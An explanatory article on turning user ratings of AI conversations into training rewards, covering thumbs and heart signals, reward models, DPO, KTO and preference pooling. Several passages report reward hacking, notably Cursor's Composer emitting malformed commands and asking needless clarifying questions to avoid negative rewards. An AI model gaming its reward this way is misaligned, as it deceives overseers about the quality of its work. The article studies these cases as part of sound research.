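# How user ratings of AI conversations are combined into training signals

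## What feedback do users give, and what has to be combined?

Companies that run AI assistants, including OpenAI with ChatGPT and Meta with Meta AI, collect users' reactions to conversations and train later versions of the assistant on them. Some reactions are deliberate, such as a thumbs-up, a heart, or a choice between two answers. Others are behaviours, such as rephrasing a question, leaving, or coming back the next day. The usual training methods need a numerical score, called the *reward*, for the assistant's replies, and users almost never supply one. Developers therefore construct rewards from these reactions by averaging and weighting them and guessing which part of a conversation each one was about.

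The guesses matter because quality varies within a conversation. Psychologists have reported that people judge a past experience largely by its most intense moment and its last one, a pattern called the peak–end rule. If users rate conversations that way, an assistant trained on their ratings might learn to give one impressive answer and a pleasant goodbye, with mediocre answers in between that do little to lower its rating. Whether this happens depends partly on the users and partly on how developers combine their feedback.

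A *turn* is one user message and the system's reply. An *episode* is the unit that somebody rates, usually a whole conversation.

### Reactions and the units they describe

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) separates *explicit* feedback, which people intend as feedback, from *implicit* feedback, which is a side effect of something they were doing anyway. Papers differ on where to draw this line. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classes the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in Meta AI as implicit. But users have to long-press a reply and pick the heart, which is a deliberate judgement, so the reaction counts as explicit by the survey's definition.

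Users mostly give explicit feedback on a single reply. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), one of the most common techniques for models in public use is to put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a specific response. Another is to show the user two replies to the same message side by side and ask them to pick one. The book reproduces such a pair from ChatGPT in which the two answers are very close in content, so the developer learns little from the choice. Even a clear choice shows only which reply the user preferred, not whether either was good. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) regard pairwise comparison as a very limited way for people to express themselves and argue for richer kinds of feedback.

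A star rating can cover a reply or a whole conversation, depending on what users are asked to rate. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trains the chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team experimented with five user signals: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user continues within ten minutes. All five refer to the latest reply rather than the whole conversation. A user who presses thumbs-up under the last reply may mean that the reply was good or that the whole conversation was, and the developer records the same event either way.

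The richest implicit feedback is the user's next message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort it into praise and four kinds of complaint: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing. They labelled 109 real conversations message by message. In the conversations from LMSYS, a site where people try out and compare chatbots, 43 of 74 second messages contained feedback, as did 24 of 25 messages from the fifth on. Praise was rare. The figure for later messages may be misleading because it comes from few messages, and users who got what they wanted may have left by then.

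Labelling such messages automatically is difficult. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini do it, the model matched the human labels on 42 to 55 per cent of messages, depending on how fine the categories were (newer models may do better). *WildReward* (2026) grades the user's next message for satisfaction. If that message is unclear, such as "Okay, next question", the instructions allow the grader to raise or lower the grade based on the quality of the assistant's reply, in which case the grade records the grader's opinion rather than the user's.

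In programming tools, users' behaviour is more informative. The code editor Cursor suggests the programmer's next edit, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, use acceptances and rejections of those suggestions as training data. For Cursor's larger coding model, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, track whether an edit stays in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up. Users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit, but they expect that as the model takes on longer tasks in the background, users will respond less often, and to a complete outcome.

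Some signals describe a person over days or weeks and no reply in particular. Meta's measure of retention, as Han and colleagues define it, is whether a user is still active between days 8 and 14 after first trying the assistant. They found that a share of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day went with 8 per cent higher odds of retention; for thumbs-up the figure was 5 per cent, and for thumbs-down the odds were 7 per cent lower. The analysis controlled for how much people used the assistant on that first day, but it remains a correlation, and cheerful people may simply both click more and return more. Nie and colleagues compare versions of their model by a measure of engagement over one week. For each user it is the fraction of periods in the week in which that user was active,

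Ȳᵢ = (1/D) · Σ Yᵢ,d ,

where D is the number of periods and Yᵢ,d is 1 if user i was active in period d and 0 otherwise. They then average over users. Such a figure can tell a company which of two models people return to. It cannot tell anyone which sentence brought them back, and Han and colleagues warn that signals as distant as retention are much harder to predict from the model's replies. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) tries to join the short and the long view: its method learns from what users write in reply and from their long-term conversation history, and it measures improvement user by user.

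| Reaction | Kind | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down, heart | explicit | one reply, at least formally |
| Choice between two replies | explicit | two replies to the same message |
| Written comment | explicit | usually one reply |
| Star rating | explicit | a reply or a conversation |
| Praise, rephrasing or correction in the next message | implicit | the previous reply |
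| Asking for the reply again | implicit | the rejected reply |
| Continuing within ten minutes | implicit | the latest reply, perhaps the conversation so far |
| Accepting a code suggestion, keeping an edit | implicit | one piece of output |
| Returning the next day or in the second week | implicit | a user's experience over time |

### From judgements to a changed model

The standard way to train an assistant on people's reactions is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries things, receives a reward for each attempt, and shifts towards whatever earned more. A programmer normally writes the rule that sets the rewards. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for "a good reply", so RLHF learns it from people.

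After collecting the judgements, developers fit a second model to them, called the *reward model*. It takes the conversation so far (x) and a candidate reply (y) and returns a number r(x, y), which is higher for replies people would probably approve of. If the judgements are clicks, the number can be a probability. Meta's P[Love], for instance, estimates how likely a reply is to receive a heart. A reward model of this sort is called a *user signal model*. It can score any reply, including the large majority that no user reacted to, so a quirk in the habits of the few people who click can affect every conversation.

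Developers next train the assistant itself, which is called the *policy* in this role because it is in effect a rule for choosing replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how developers give the model a prompt, let it write responses, rate them with the reward signals, and adjust the model to make higher-rated responses more likely.

Left to run, this process goes wrong. A reward model is only reliable near the sort of replies on which developers fitted it, and a policy under pressure for high scores will sooner or later find odd replies that the reward model overrates. Raising the measured reward without raising the quality behind it is *reward hacking*. The usual restraint is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, typically the one from which training started. Developers then maximise, roughly,

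average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the two differ in the probabilities they give to possible replies. The smaller β is, the further the policy can move from the reference model to increase the reward. The reference model can also change during training. Nie and colleagues use a running average of the initial model and later versions, so their reference model changes with the policy, but more slowly.

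Then the cycle starts again with new conversations. Meta went through 15 versions of its character model this way, and Cursor reports it can ship a new version of its coding model as often as every five hours.

### People who must judge and people who may

Much of the data for RLHF comes from paid annotators, who, unlike users, judge what developers put in front of them. In Meta's work on chat characters, some annotators receive a conversation history and assess the final reply, while others chat with the character themselves and assess its reply after every turn. Meta also decides which conversations to include. For example, at least 10 per cent of the sample must be first turns, because first impressions matter to the product. Even an unremarkable reply in the middle of a conversation can therefore be assessed.

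Users don't have to rate messages. Han and colleagues found that around one in a thousand Meta AI messages receives a heart, and they report that people often use the heart to end a conversation warmly. Nie and colleagues likewise saw that users left early clarifying questions unrated and gave a thumbs-up only to the final concrete answer. When a user doesn't rate a middle turn, the turn may have been fine or poor, or the user may have been busy reading.

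Statisticians would describe such ratings as *missing not at random*, because whether a rating exists depends on the quality it is supposed to measure. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, base their analysis on the assumption that dissatisfied users are more likely to react than satisfied ones. That may well be true when users can give a thumbs up or thumbs down, but it can hardly be true when the only button is a heart, since unhappy users then have nothing to press. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the button.

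Annotators are not necessarily better judges than users overall. Users know what they wanted, while annotators follow guidelines and have no stake in the answer. The people who write those guidelines may also have different priorities from someone with a real problem. But users choose when to give feedback, so some moments of a conversation produce far more data than others.

### Three points of combination

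Users do the first combining themselves. When they rate a conversation of five or fifty turns with one click, they decide, mostly without noticing, how much each part counts. A thumbs-up carries a single bit of information, so a developer cannot infer from it how the user weighted the parts.

The second is *credit assignment*, which means deciding how much each turn contributed to a rating. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that feedback on a whole episode gives the judge more context but leaves the developer to work out which steps led to the rating. Feedback on single steps is far easier to learn from but tedious to give. Much of the theory relies on a *sum-of-rewards assumption*, that a person judges an episode by adding up the value of its steps with equal weight. Deployed systems often assign all the credit to one reply instead. In the data for P[Love], each example holds up to ten turns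 of history, the latest prompt, the reply, and a label of 1 if that reply got a heart or 0 if it didn't. The earlier turns serve as context and get none of the credit.

Finally, developers combine the judgements of many users, and combine those with other rewards. A user who often gives hearts adds more positive examples than one who never does, unless the developers correct for it. Developers also have to decide how much weight to give each reward. In their experiments, Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and tried weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 for hearts. OpenAI also trains ChatGPT on a set of weighted signals. In April 2025 it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in an update that it withdrew within days.

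### Two conversations, A and B

An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose someone could score the quality of every turn from 0 to 10. Conversation A scores 6, 6, 6, 6, 6, and conversation B scores 3, 3, 9, 3, 8.

| Rule for judging the whole | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all turns | 6 | 5.2 |
| Average of peak and end | 6 | 8.5 |
| Last turn alone | 6 | 8 |

A has the higher mean, but B scores much higher on both the average of peak and end and the last turn. Those two scores also depend on the order of the ratings. If B's turns had been rated 9, 8, 3, 3 and 3, in that order, the mean would still be 5.2, but the average of peak and end would fall to 6 and the last-turn score to 3.

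Suppose users press thumbs-up whenever their overall impression exceeds 7, and they form that impression from the peak and the end of the conversation. B then gets a thumbs-up and A gets nothing. If the developer credits the click to the reply above it and counts silence as 0, as in the data for P[Love], B's last reply counts as a success. Every other reply in both conversations counts as 0, including the one of quality 9, so the developer can't distinguish the replies of quality 6 from those of quality 3. Crediting the click to all five replies in B doesn't fix this, because three replies of quality 3 then count as successes while A's five replies of quality 6 do not. Pooling ratings across users doesn't help either. If a thousand users have conversation A and a hundred have conversation B, the log contains a hundred thumbs-ups, all for B.

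The scores are made up, and real conversations do not come with a number on each turn. The mean is also only one way to measure a conversation. A programmer who only needs the bug fixed by the end may reasonably prefer B. A patient asking about drug doses may care most about the worst reply, which scores 6 in A and 3 in B. Averaging the scores treats every turn as equally important, which is a sensible default only when nobody knows which turns mattered to the user.

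## How does a click on one reply become a reward?

Suppose a user asks an assistant to repair a spreadsheet formula. The first three attempts fail, the fourth works, and the user presses the thumbs-up under it. The company now has a record linking the thumbs-up to that reply and the messages before it. Before using that record to train the model, developers have to decide whether to keep it and how to interpret the three unrated replies.

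### From the log to a labelled example

A company with millions of users can't train on every conversation. For Meta's chat characters, Nie and colleagues first remove conversations that fail automated safety checks or contain details that could identify someone. They then turn each prompt into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and drop prompts whose embeddings are very similar to those of other prompts. Finally, they adjust the sample to fit quotas. No character may account for more than 3 per cent of the conversations, and the team also monitors the mix of languages, user intentions and conversation lengths.

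Some problems remain in the labels after filtering. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing was right, so Meta's heart predictor, P[Love], sometimes gives valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried filtering out these examples with a small safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They kept most of the data unchanged, including adversarial conversations, and used a separate safety reward to compensate.

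Each remaining record becomes a context x, a reply y and a label s of 1 or 0, as in the data for P[Love]. For the thumbs-up on the spreadsheet formula, x contains the three failed attempts and the user's complaints about them, y is the fourth reply, and s is 1.

### The loss for single replies

The raw output of a user signal model is a number u, which can be of any size. The logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ) converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Both Meta teams fit their models by minimising the *binary cross-entropy*,

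L = −[ s · log σ(u) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(u)) ],

averaged over the examples. If the user reacted, only the first term counts: a predicted probability of 0.8 gives a loss of 0.22, and a prediction of 0.1 gives 2.30. If the user did not react, only the second term counts, and high predictions are the costly ones. The lowest average loss comes from predicting the true frequency with which users react to that sort of reply in that sort of context.

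How often users react is not the same as how often they are pleased. If only pleased users press the button, then

P(s = 1) = q · c,

where q is the share of users whom the reply pleased and c is the share of those who bothered to press. Imagine that a clarifying question and a warm goodbye each please 80 per cent of users, but that pleased users press once in 2,000 times after the question and once in 200 times after the goodbye. The classifier will correctly predict 0.0004 for the question and 0.004 for the goodbye. Anyone who reads those numbers as quality will conclude that the goodbye was ten times better.

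This matters less if c depends only on the context, because training usually compares several candidate replies to the same message, and a factor they all share doesn't change their order. The order can change if the reply itself affects c, for example by sounding like the end of the conversation.

### What a missing click counts as

Han and colleagues count a message without a heart as 0. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a model fitted to the raw data could do well by predicting almost zero for everything. They therefore built a set of one million examples in which 10 per cent have hearts. This multiplies the odds of a heart by about 111, so a score of 50 per cent on the rebalanced data corresponds to a real chance of roughly 0.9 per cent. The scores therefore overstate the chance of a heart, but rebalancing should preserve the order of the replies, which is enough for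 ranking them.

The alternative is to discard replies that got no rating and compare only thumbs-up with thumbs-down. The two choices can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 detailed answers, which get 10 thumbs-ups and 5 thumbs-downs, and 1,000 short ones, which get 2 thumbs-ups and no thumbs-downs.

| Treatment of silence | Detailed answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
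| Counts as 0 | 1.0% positive | 0.2% positive |
| Discarded | 67% positive | 100% positive |

Counting a missing click as 0 favours replies that prompt people to click. Discarding missing clicks favours replies on which the few clickers agree, and in this example the estimate for short answers is then based on only two people's clicks. Neither method recovers what the silent users thought, and they make up more than 98 per cent of the total here. If the only button is a heart, missing clicks can't be discarded, because the classifier would have only positive examples.

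In code editors the user's silence is easier to interpret, because a programmer who wants a suggestion has to accept it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this set-up, in which the editor reports a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or does not press Tab within ten seconds. A long suggestion is therefore treated as rejected in training if the programmer spends eleven seconds reading it before accepting it.

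Discarding examples can also backfire when the model affects which ones developers discard. Cursor's coding model Composer issues commands to read files or run programs, and Jackson and colleagues originally dropped examples with malformed commands. A malformed command therefore let Composer avoid a negative reward on a task it would probably fail, and it learned to produce them. The team fixed this by counting malformed commands as failures.

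### The loss for pairs

When someone compares two replies to the same message, developers normally use the *Bradley–Terry* model, which dates from 1952. It gives each reply a score r and assumes that the probability of choosing reply y₁ over reply y₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ).

The probability is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, 73 per cent when the gap is 1, and 88 per cent when the gap is 2. The loss for one comparison is −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where y₁ is the reply the person chose, so training raises the scores of chosen replies relative to rejected ones.

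Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the result of this formula. This is useful because anything the two replies share cancels out, including the user's mood and how late in the conversation the replies come. But it also means that scores from different conversations aren't comparable. Nie and colleagues had this problem when they tried to find difficult prompts by picking those whose replies had the lowest average scores. Longer conversations got systematically lower scores, and role-play and romantic chats were over-represented fourfold. The team switched to picking prompts whose candidate replies varied widely in score.

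A thumbs-up doesn't come with a second reply to compare, so this loss can't use the rating from the user in the spreadsheet example. Meta gets its pairs from paid annotators. Nie and colleagues filter out some of these pairs based on how much the replies differ in length or number of emojis, so that the model doesn't learn to prefer answers just because they are long. They use the resulting preference model as their main reward and supplement it with the user signal models.

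### Training on thumbs without a reward model

Developers can also skip the reward model. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) takes as its reward the extent to which training has made a reply more likely than it was under the reference model:

r̂(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ].

As before, π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the scale. Training the policy directly on the Bradley–Terry loss, with r̂ as the reward, makes chosen replies more likely relative to rejected ones, but it still requires pairs of replies.

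*Kahneman–Tversky Optimization* (KTO), which Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, works with single replies that carry a good or bad label. It compares r̂ with a baseline z, which is the average of r̂ over the replies that the policy would itself write. Training then maximises

λ₊ · σ(r̂ − z) for a thumbs-up and λ₋ · σ(z − r̂) for a thumbs-down.

A thumbs-up therefore pushes a reply's r̂ above the baseline, and a thumbs-down pushes it below. Because σ flattens at both ends, a reply already far on the correct side has little further effect. Developers can use the weights λ₊ and λ₋ to make a thumbs-down count for more than a thumbs-up, or to compensate when one is much more common than the other.

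The name KTO refers to prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and that losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. KTO models this loss aversion. The name is misleading for conversation ratings because Kahneman also worked on the peak–end rule, which KTO does not model. KTO treats five thumbs in one conversation as five separate examples, and its formula has no term for their order.

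### Mixing the score with other rewards

Developers who do use a reward model seldom use only one. The textbook way to combine several is a weighted sum,

R(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + …

Suppose two replies are equally safe, but one scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for hearts, while the other, which is friendlier and less useful, scores 0.7 and 0.6. Han and colleagues' moderate version gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and hearts a weight of 0.1, so the more helpful reply scores higher, 0.58 to 0.55. If the weight on hearts is raised to 0.3, as in their aggressive version, the friendlier reply scores higher, 0.67 to 0.62. The order flips when the weight on hearts passes 0.175, and nothing in the users' data determines whether the weight should be above or below that.

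The weights work as intended only if the scores have similar ranges. Raw heart probabilities differ by fractions of a percentage point, while a helpfulness score varies by several points, so even a weight of 0.3 on the heart probability would have almost no effect.

In practice, Han and colleagues gave each reward its own prompts instead of adding up three scores for every reply. They used instruction and reasoning tasks for helpfulness, adversarial requests for safety, and messages from ordinary traffic for hearts. On the prompts set aside for hearts, a charming but useless reply therefore loses no points for being useless. The trade-off between the rewards happens inside the model, which uses the same parameters for all three tasks.

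### Ranking candidates or optimising directly

The cautious way to use a score is to rank replies with it. Nie and colleagues take a prompt from user traffic, generate several candidate replies, and keep the one with the highest score if it clears a threshold. They then fine-tune the model to imitate the replies they kept, which is called *rejection sampling*. Picking the best of four candidates makes any reply at most four times as likely as before, so a bizarre reply that the model would write once in a million attempts can't become common in one round, even if the reward model scores it far too highly.

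Reinforcement learning repeats the cycle of writing and scoring many times, so small shifts compound. The line between reinforcement learning and picking the best of several candidates is blurry. Han and colleagues do reinforcement learning by picking the best of four candidates, but they repeat this for about 10,000 steps. Nie and colleagues concluded that their user signal models were too easy to exploit under direct optimisation, so they used predictions of a thumbs-up and of the user continuing only for ranking.

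A third option is to leave the model alone and use the score as a filter. According to an analysis from 2022 that Jackson and colleagues cite, the coding assistant GitHub Copilot computed a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15 per cent. (Their best guess is that the score predicted acceptance.) For Cursor's own suggestion tool, Tab, they preferred to train the model not to make bad suggestions in the first place. In their simplified account, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

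0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive exactly when p exceeds 25 per cent. The model can thus learn when to stay silent without anyone building a separate predictor of acceptance.

Cursor uses the users' reactions directly as the reward, so there is no reward model that could be wrong about the users. The method, a *policy gradient*, makes each action more or less likely in proportion to the reward it earned. Its practical drawback is that the reactions must be to the current version of the model, because data from an older version no longer gives a correct estimate of which way to adjust. Cursor therefore needs to release a new version and collect reactions to it for every training step, which took between one and a half and two hours in September 2025. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Together, these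 figures imply about the same number of accepted suggestions as before, so the improvement consisted almost entirely of interrupting people less.

The same approach had smaller effects on the larger model Composer. Edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Composer also learned a new way to avoid bad rewards. It couldn't lose points for code it had not written, so it asked a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. The share of replies containing edits dropped until the team changed the reward. This behaviour is harder to spot than a malformed command because asking is often the right thing to do.

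### Reading the next message as feedback

Most people don't click a rating button, but many send another message, which may contain feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. They found that 26.5 per cent of the messages were renewed attempts at an earlier request with some feedback attached, and 1.3 per cent were praise. After the fifth turn, 83 per cent were renewed attempts with feedback. When the next message contains feedback, it is therefore nearly always a complaint, unlike a heart, which can only express approval.

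A complaint is useful because it often explains what was wrong. Jin and colleagues give the model its unsatisfactory reply and the user's complaint, and ask for a rewrite. They then train on the pair with DPO, treating the rewrite as preferred to the original and adding a summary of the user's tastes drawn from past conversations. They had OpenAI's o3 model compare new replies with ChatGPT's original ones. Llama-3.1-8B won 32.5 per cent of these comparisons before training and 52 per cent after. Ten people judged 50 turns each and preferred the trained model to the starting one 72.6 per cent of the time.

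How much of this came from the users is less clear. A version that rewrote the same replies without seeing the complaints reached 46.3 per cent, so about 14 of the 19.5 points didn't depend on anything the users had said about the reply. The method also relies on a conventional reward model to throw out bad rewrites and low-quality examples. Without that filter, the reported gain shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. The researchers had also replaced ChatGPT's replies in the data with Llama's, to avoid training on another company's output, so the users' complaints were about replies that were no longer there.

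In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) looked for feedback in conversations from LMSYS. They read 223 conversations by hand and found 101 instances of feedback in 77 of them. Nine of the instances were praise. A language model then searched for the same instances. It flagged 134 passages, of which 58 were correct (a precision of 43 per cent), and missed 43 of the 101 instances. It did not mistake praise for complaint or the reverse. Run on the full collection, the method yielded about 174,000 examples, with some 15 complaints for every instance of praise.

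A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 8,000 replies that users had praised beat the original model in 78 per cent of comparisons, with GPT-4 as judge. But a model fine-tuned on the same number of randomly chosen replies won 75 per cent, so most of the benefit came from training on chats of any sort. Adding the clearest complaints to the praised replies, using KTO, raised the win rate to 79 per cent. With two other automated judges, the improvement was 3 and 4 points. These gains are small, but it is perhaps surprising that the labels help at all, since they are wrong more often than right.

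The most convincing evidence comes from *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), in which people played a game with a model. They described abstract shapes, and the model had to select the right three to five out of ten over several turns. After each round of games, an unmodified copy of the model read what the players had written and labelled each selection as good or bad, and in some versions as neutral. The researchers then retrained the playing model for the next round. Over six rounds, its success rate rose from 31 to 82 per cent. The researchers also put the original model back into play during the last round, and it succeeded only 33 per cent of the time, so the improvement didn't come just from players getting better at describing shapes.

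Chen and colleagues also compared ways of using the labels. Imitating only the selections with positive labels worked best. Reinforcement learning with rewards of 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −0.1 for bad came second. KTO came last, and one version deteriorated until it produced commands such as "Deselect select". They suspect that KTO works poorly when the model is retrained repeatedly, and note that a complaint rules out one selection of very many without indicating the right one. KTO's poor result here doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of Don-Yehiya and colleagues, who trained with KTO once and used only explicit corrections.

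Methods that read follow-up messages also need a rule for users who don't comment on a reply. Under the instructions in Chen and colleagues' experiment, it is a good sign if the player simply moves on to the next step, while in Jin and colleagues' rewriting method, a user who moves on to a new request provides no label. The last reply of a conversation has no next message, so Chen and colleagues leave it out of the training data. In the spreadsheet example, a method that reads follow-ups would collect three complaints about the failed attempts. If the user closed the window once the formula worked, the method would record nothing about the reply that fixed the formula.

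## What happens when many users' ratings are pooled?

Nearly all users agree when a spreadsheet formula works, but they disagree far more about whether an answer should be long or short, blunt or gentle. Developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's ratings, so each reply gets a single score even where users want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) points out that this practice assumes aggregation recovers the true signal when people disagree. That is reasonable if they disagree because some were careless, since random mistakes tend to cancel out. But if they want different things, there is no single true signal, and the result depends on how developers combine the ratings.

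### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose an assistant can answer a question with reply X or reply Y. For 60 per cent of users, X is worth 1 and Y is worth 0. For the other 40 per cent, X is worth 0 and Y is worth 5. The mean utilities are

X: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6
Y: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.0

so Y is better on average by a wide margin. But if the developer shows users both replies and they all pick their favourite, X wins 60 per cent of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss then gives X a score about 0.41 higher than Y's, and training makes X more common. The data would look exactly the same if Y were worth 500 to the minority, or 0.1.

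*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a hypothetical example with higher stakes. A chatbot advises school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users and very costly for the few who needed the money. The reward model can't score answers differently for those few because its input doesn't include users' incomes. Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information *hidden context*.

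X wins if users always choose their favourite, but it can lose if they choose with some randomness, as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. People with weak preferences will then often pick the other reply. With the utilities above, the majority would choose X only 73 per cent of the time, while the minority would choose Y more than 99 per cent of the time. X would then win 44 per cent of all comparisons, and Y would get the higher score. The inconsistency in people's choices therefore provides some information about how much they care. But X would win again if the same users were a little more decisive, as if all their utilities were multiplied by more than about 1.6.

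### Why pooled comparisons behave like a Borda count

With more than two replies, the relevant quantity is the *Borda count*, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A reply's Borda count is the share of users who prefer it to another reply, averaged over all the other replies. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss ranks replies in exactly the order of their Borda counts. The proof is short. At the lowest possible loss, each reply's predicted win rate matches its actual one:

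Borda(y) = average over z of σ( r(y) − r(z) ),

where z runs over the replies that y could face. The right-hand side increases with r(y), so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the equation back to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, in which every pair of replies appears equally often, and a reward model that can give each reply any score. Real reward models score millions of replies with the same parameters, which restricts the scores they can give. Halpern and colleagues describe a result that a model restricted in this way can rank one reply above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

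*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) illustrates the Borda count with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Red wins 7 of its 10 individual comparisons, blue wins 6 and green wins 2. RLHF would therefore favour red, although three of the five people like blue best.

Red wins only because green is on the list. Without green, blue would beat red by three votes to two. Including an option that nobody puts first can therefore change which one the model learns to produce, and in practice the options are whatever replies the developer happened to sample. The three blue supporters could also make blue win by pretending to like red least, which would cut red's wins to 4. And if the developer first replaces the votes on each pair with the majority's choice, as Halpern and colleagues say many do,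 blue wins because a majority prefers it to each of the other colours.

I wouldn't call red an obvious mistake, though.

Nobody ranks it last, but two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable over ones that divide them. Critics object that this gives bland options an advantage over distinctive ones.

Unlike mean utility, the Borda count replaces each user's utility with a percentile. A reply counts for more if the user prefers it to more of the alternatives, regardless of how strong those preferences are. This limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues see a drawback in this, because it hurts the low-income students, but also a benefit, because catering to whoever feels most strongly could be dangerous.

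The percentile can also penalize consistent quality. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives an example with three strategies for answering queries. One is not the best on any query but has the highest overall utility, and it does not rank first under the Borda count.

Pooled comparisons rank replies by mean utility if users' disagreements follow the same random pattern for every reply. The disagreements in the example of X and Y don't, because users' opinions vary much more about Y than about X. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by mean utility from comparisons alone, however many it gets.

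### Proposed remedies

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, *distributional preference learning*, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean μ and a spread s for each reply, and the probability that a user prefers reply a to reply b is

Φ( (μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large spread warns the developer that something outside the data is affecting people's judgements.

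They tested this on a dataset in which annotators had judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model was not given the criterion used for each pair. The share of variation that the model could attribute to the replies themselves was 89 per cent on the helpfulness data and 77 per cent on the harmlessness data, but only 53 per cent on the two combined. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25 per cent of prompts designed to elicit one. Another version of their method, which scored each reply by the low end of its range, did so for 13 per cent. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary model.

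That pessimism makes sense when the disagreement is about safety. It would not help the minority who want Y, because Y would lose points for being divisive.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much mean utility pooling can cost. They divide the best achievable mean utility by the one that training achieves, and call the worst-case ratio *distortion*. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that users choose with Bradley–Terry randomness, where a higher k means more consistent choices. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

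(k/2) · (1 + e⁻ᵏ) / (1 − e⁻ᵏ),

which is about 2.5 for k = 5. For the Borda count they prove that the distortion is strictly higher than this, though at most its square, or about 6.4. The penalty for drifting from the reference model can make things much worse for RLHF if the replies that users compared are unlike the ones the reference model tends to write. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be far smaller.

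An alternative called *Nash learning from human feedback* achieves the lower figure. Instead of scoring each reply, it looks for a policy that no other policy can beat in a majority of comparisons. *Jackpot!* argues for the same idea, which is known in voting theory as maximal lotteries. Among the colours, this method would choose blue. But it would still choose X over Y if users always picked their favourite, because it too uses only which reply wins each comparison, not by how much.

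Asking users better questions may help more than improving how their ratings are combined. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons from each person can be enough, under certain assumptions, to work out which types of user exist and how common they are. They also mention the time people take to choose as a clue to how strongly they feel. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue for three-way preferences instead of binary ones in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. An AI company could link ratings from the same account, but only for people who rate more than once.

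### Who reacts, and how often

Measured reaction rates suggest that the people who give feedback are a small and unusual group, but all these results are based on the assumption that they are a representative sample of users.

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 developers who used Cider Chat, a coding assistant inside Google, over nine weeks. The developers rated about 200 of 36,000 turns, in about 120 conversations. Each conversation belongs to one developer, so at most about 120 developers rated anything, and at least about two thirds gave no ratings. Nam and colleagues excluded anyone with ten or fewer requests, so these were the more active users.

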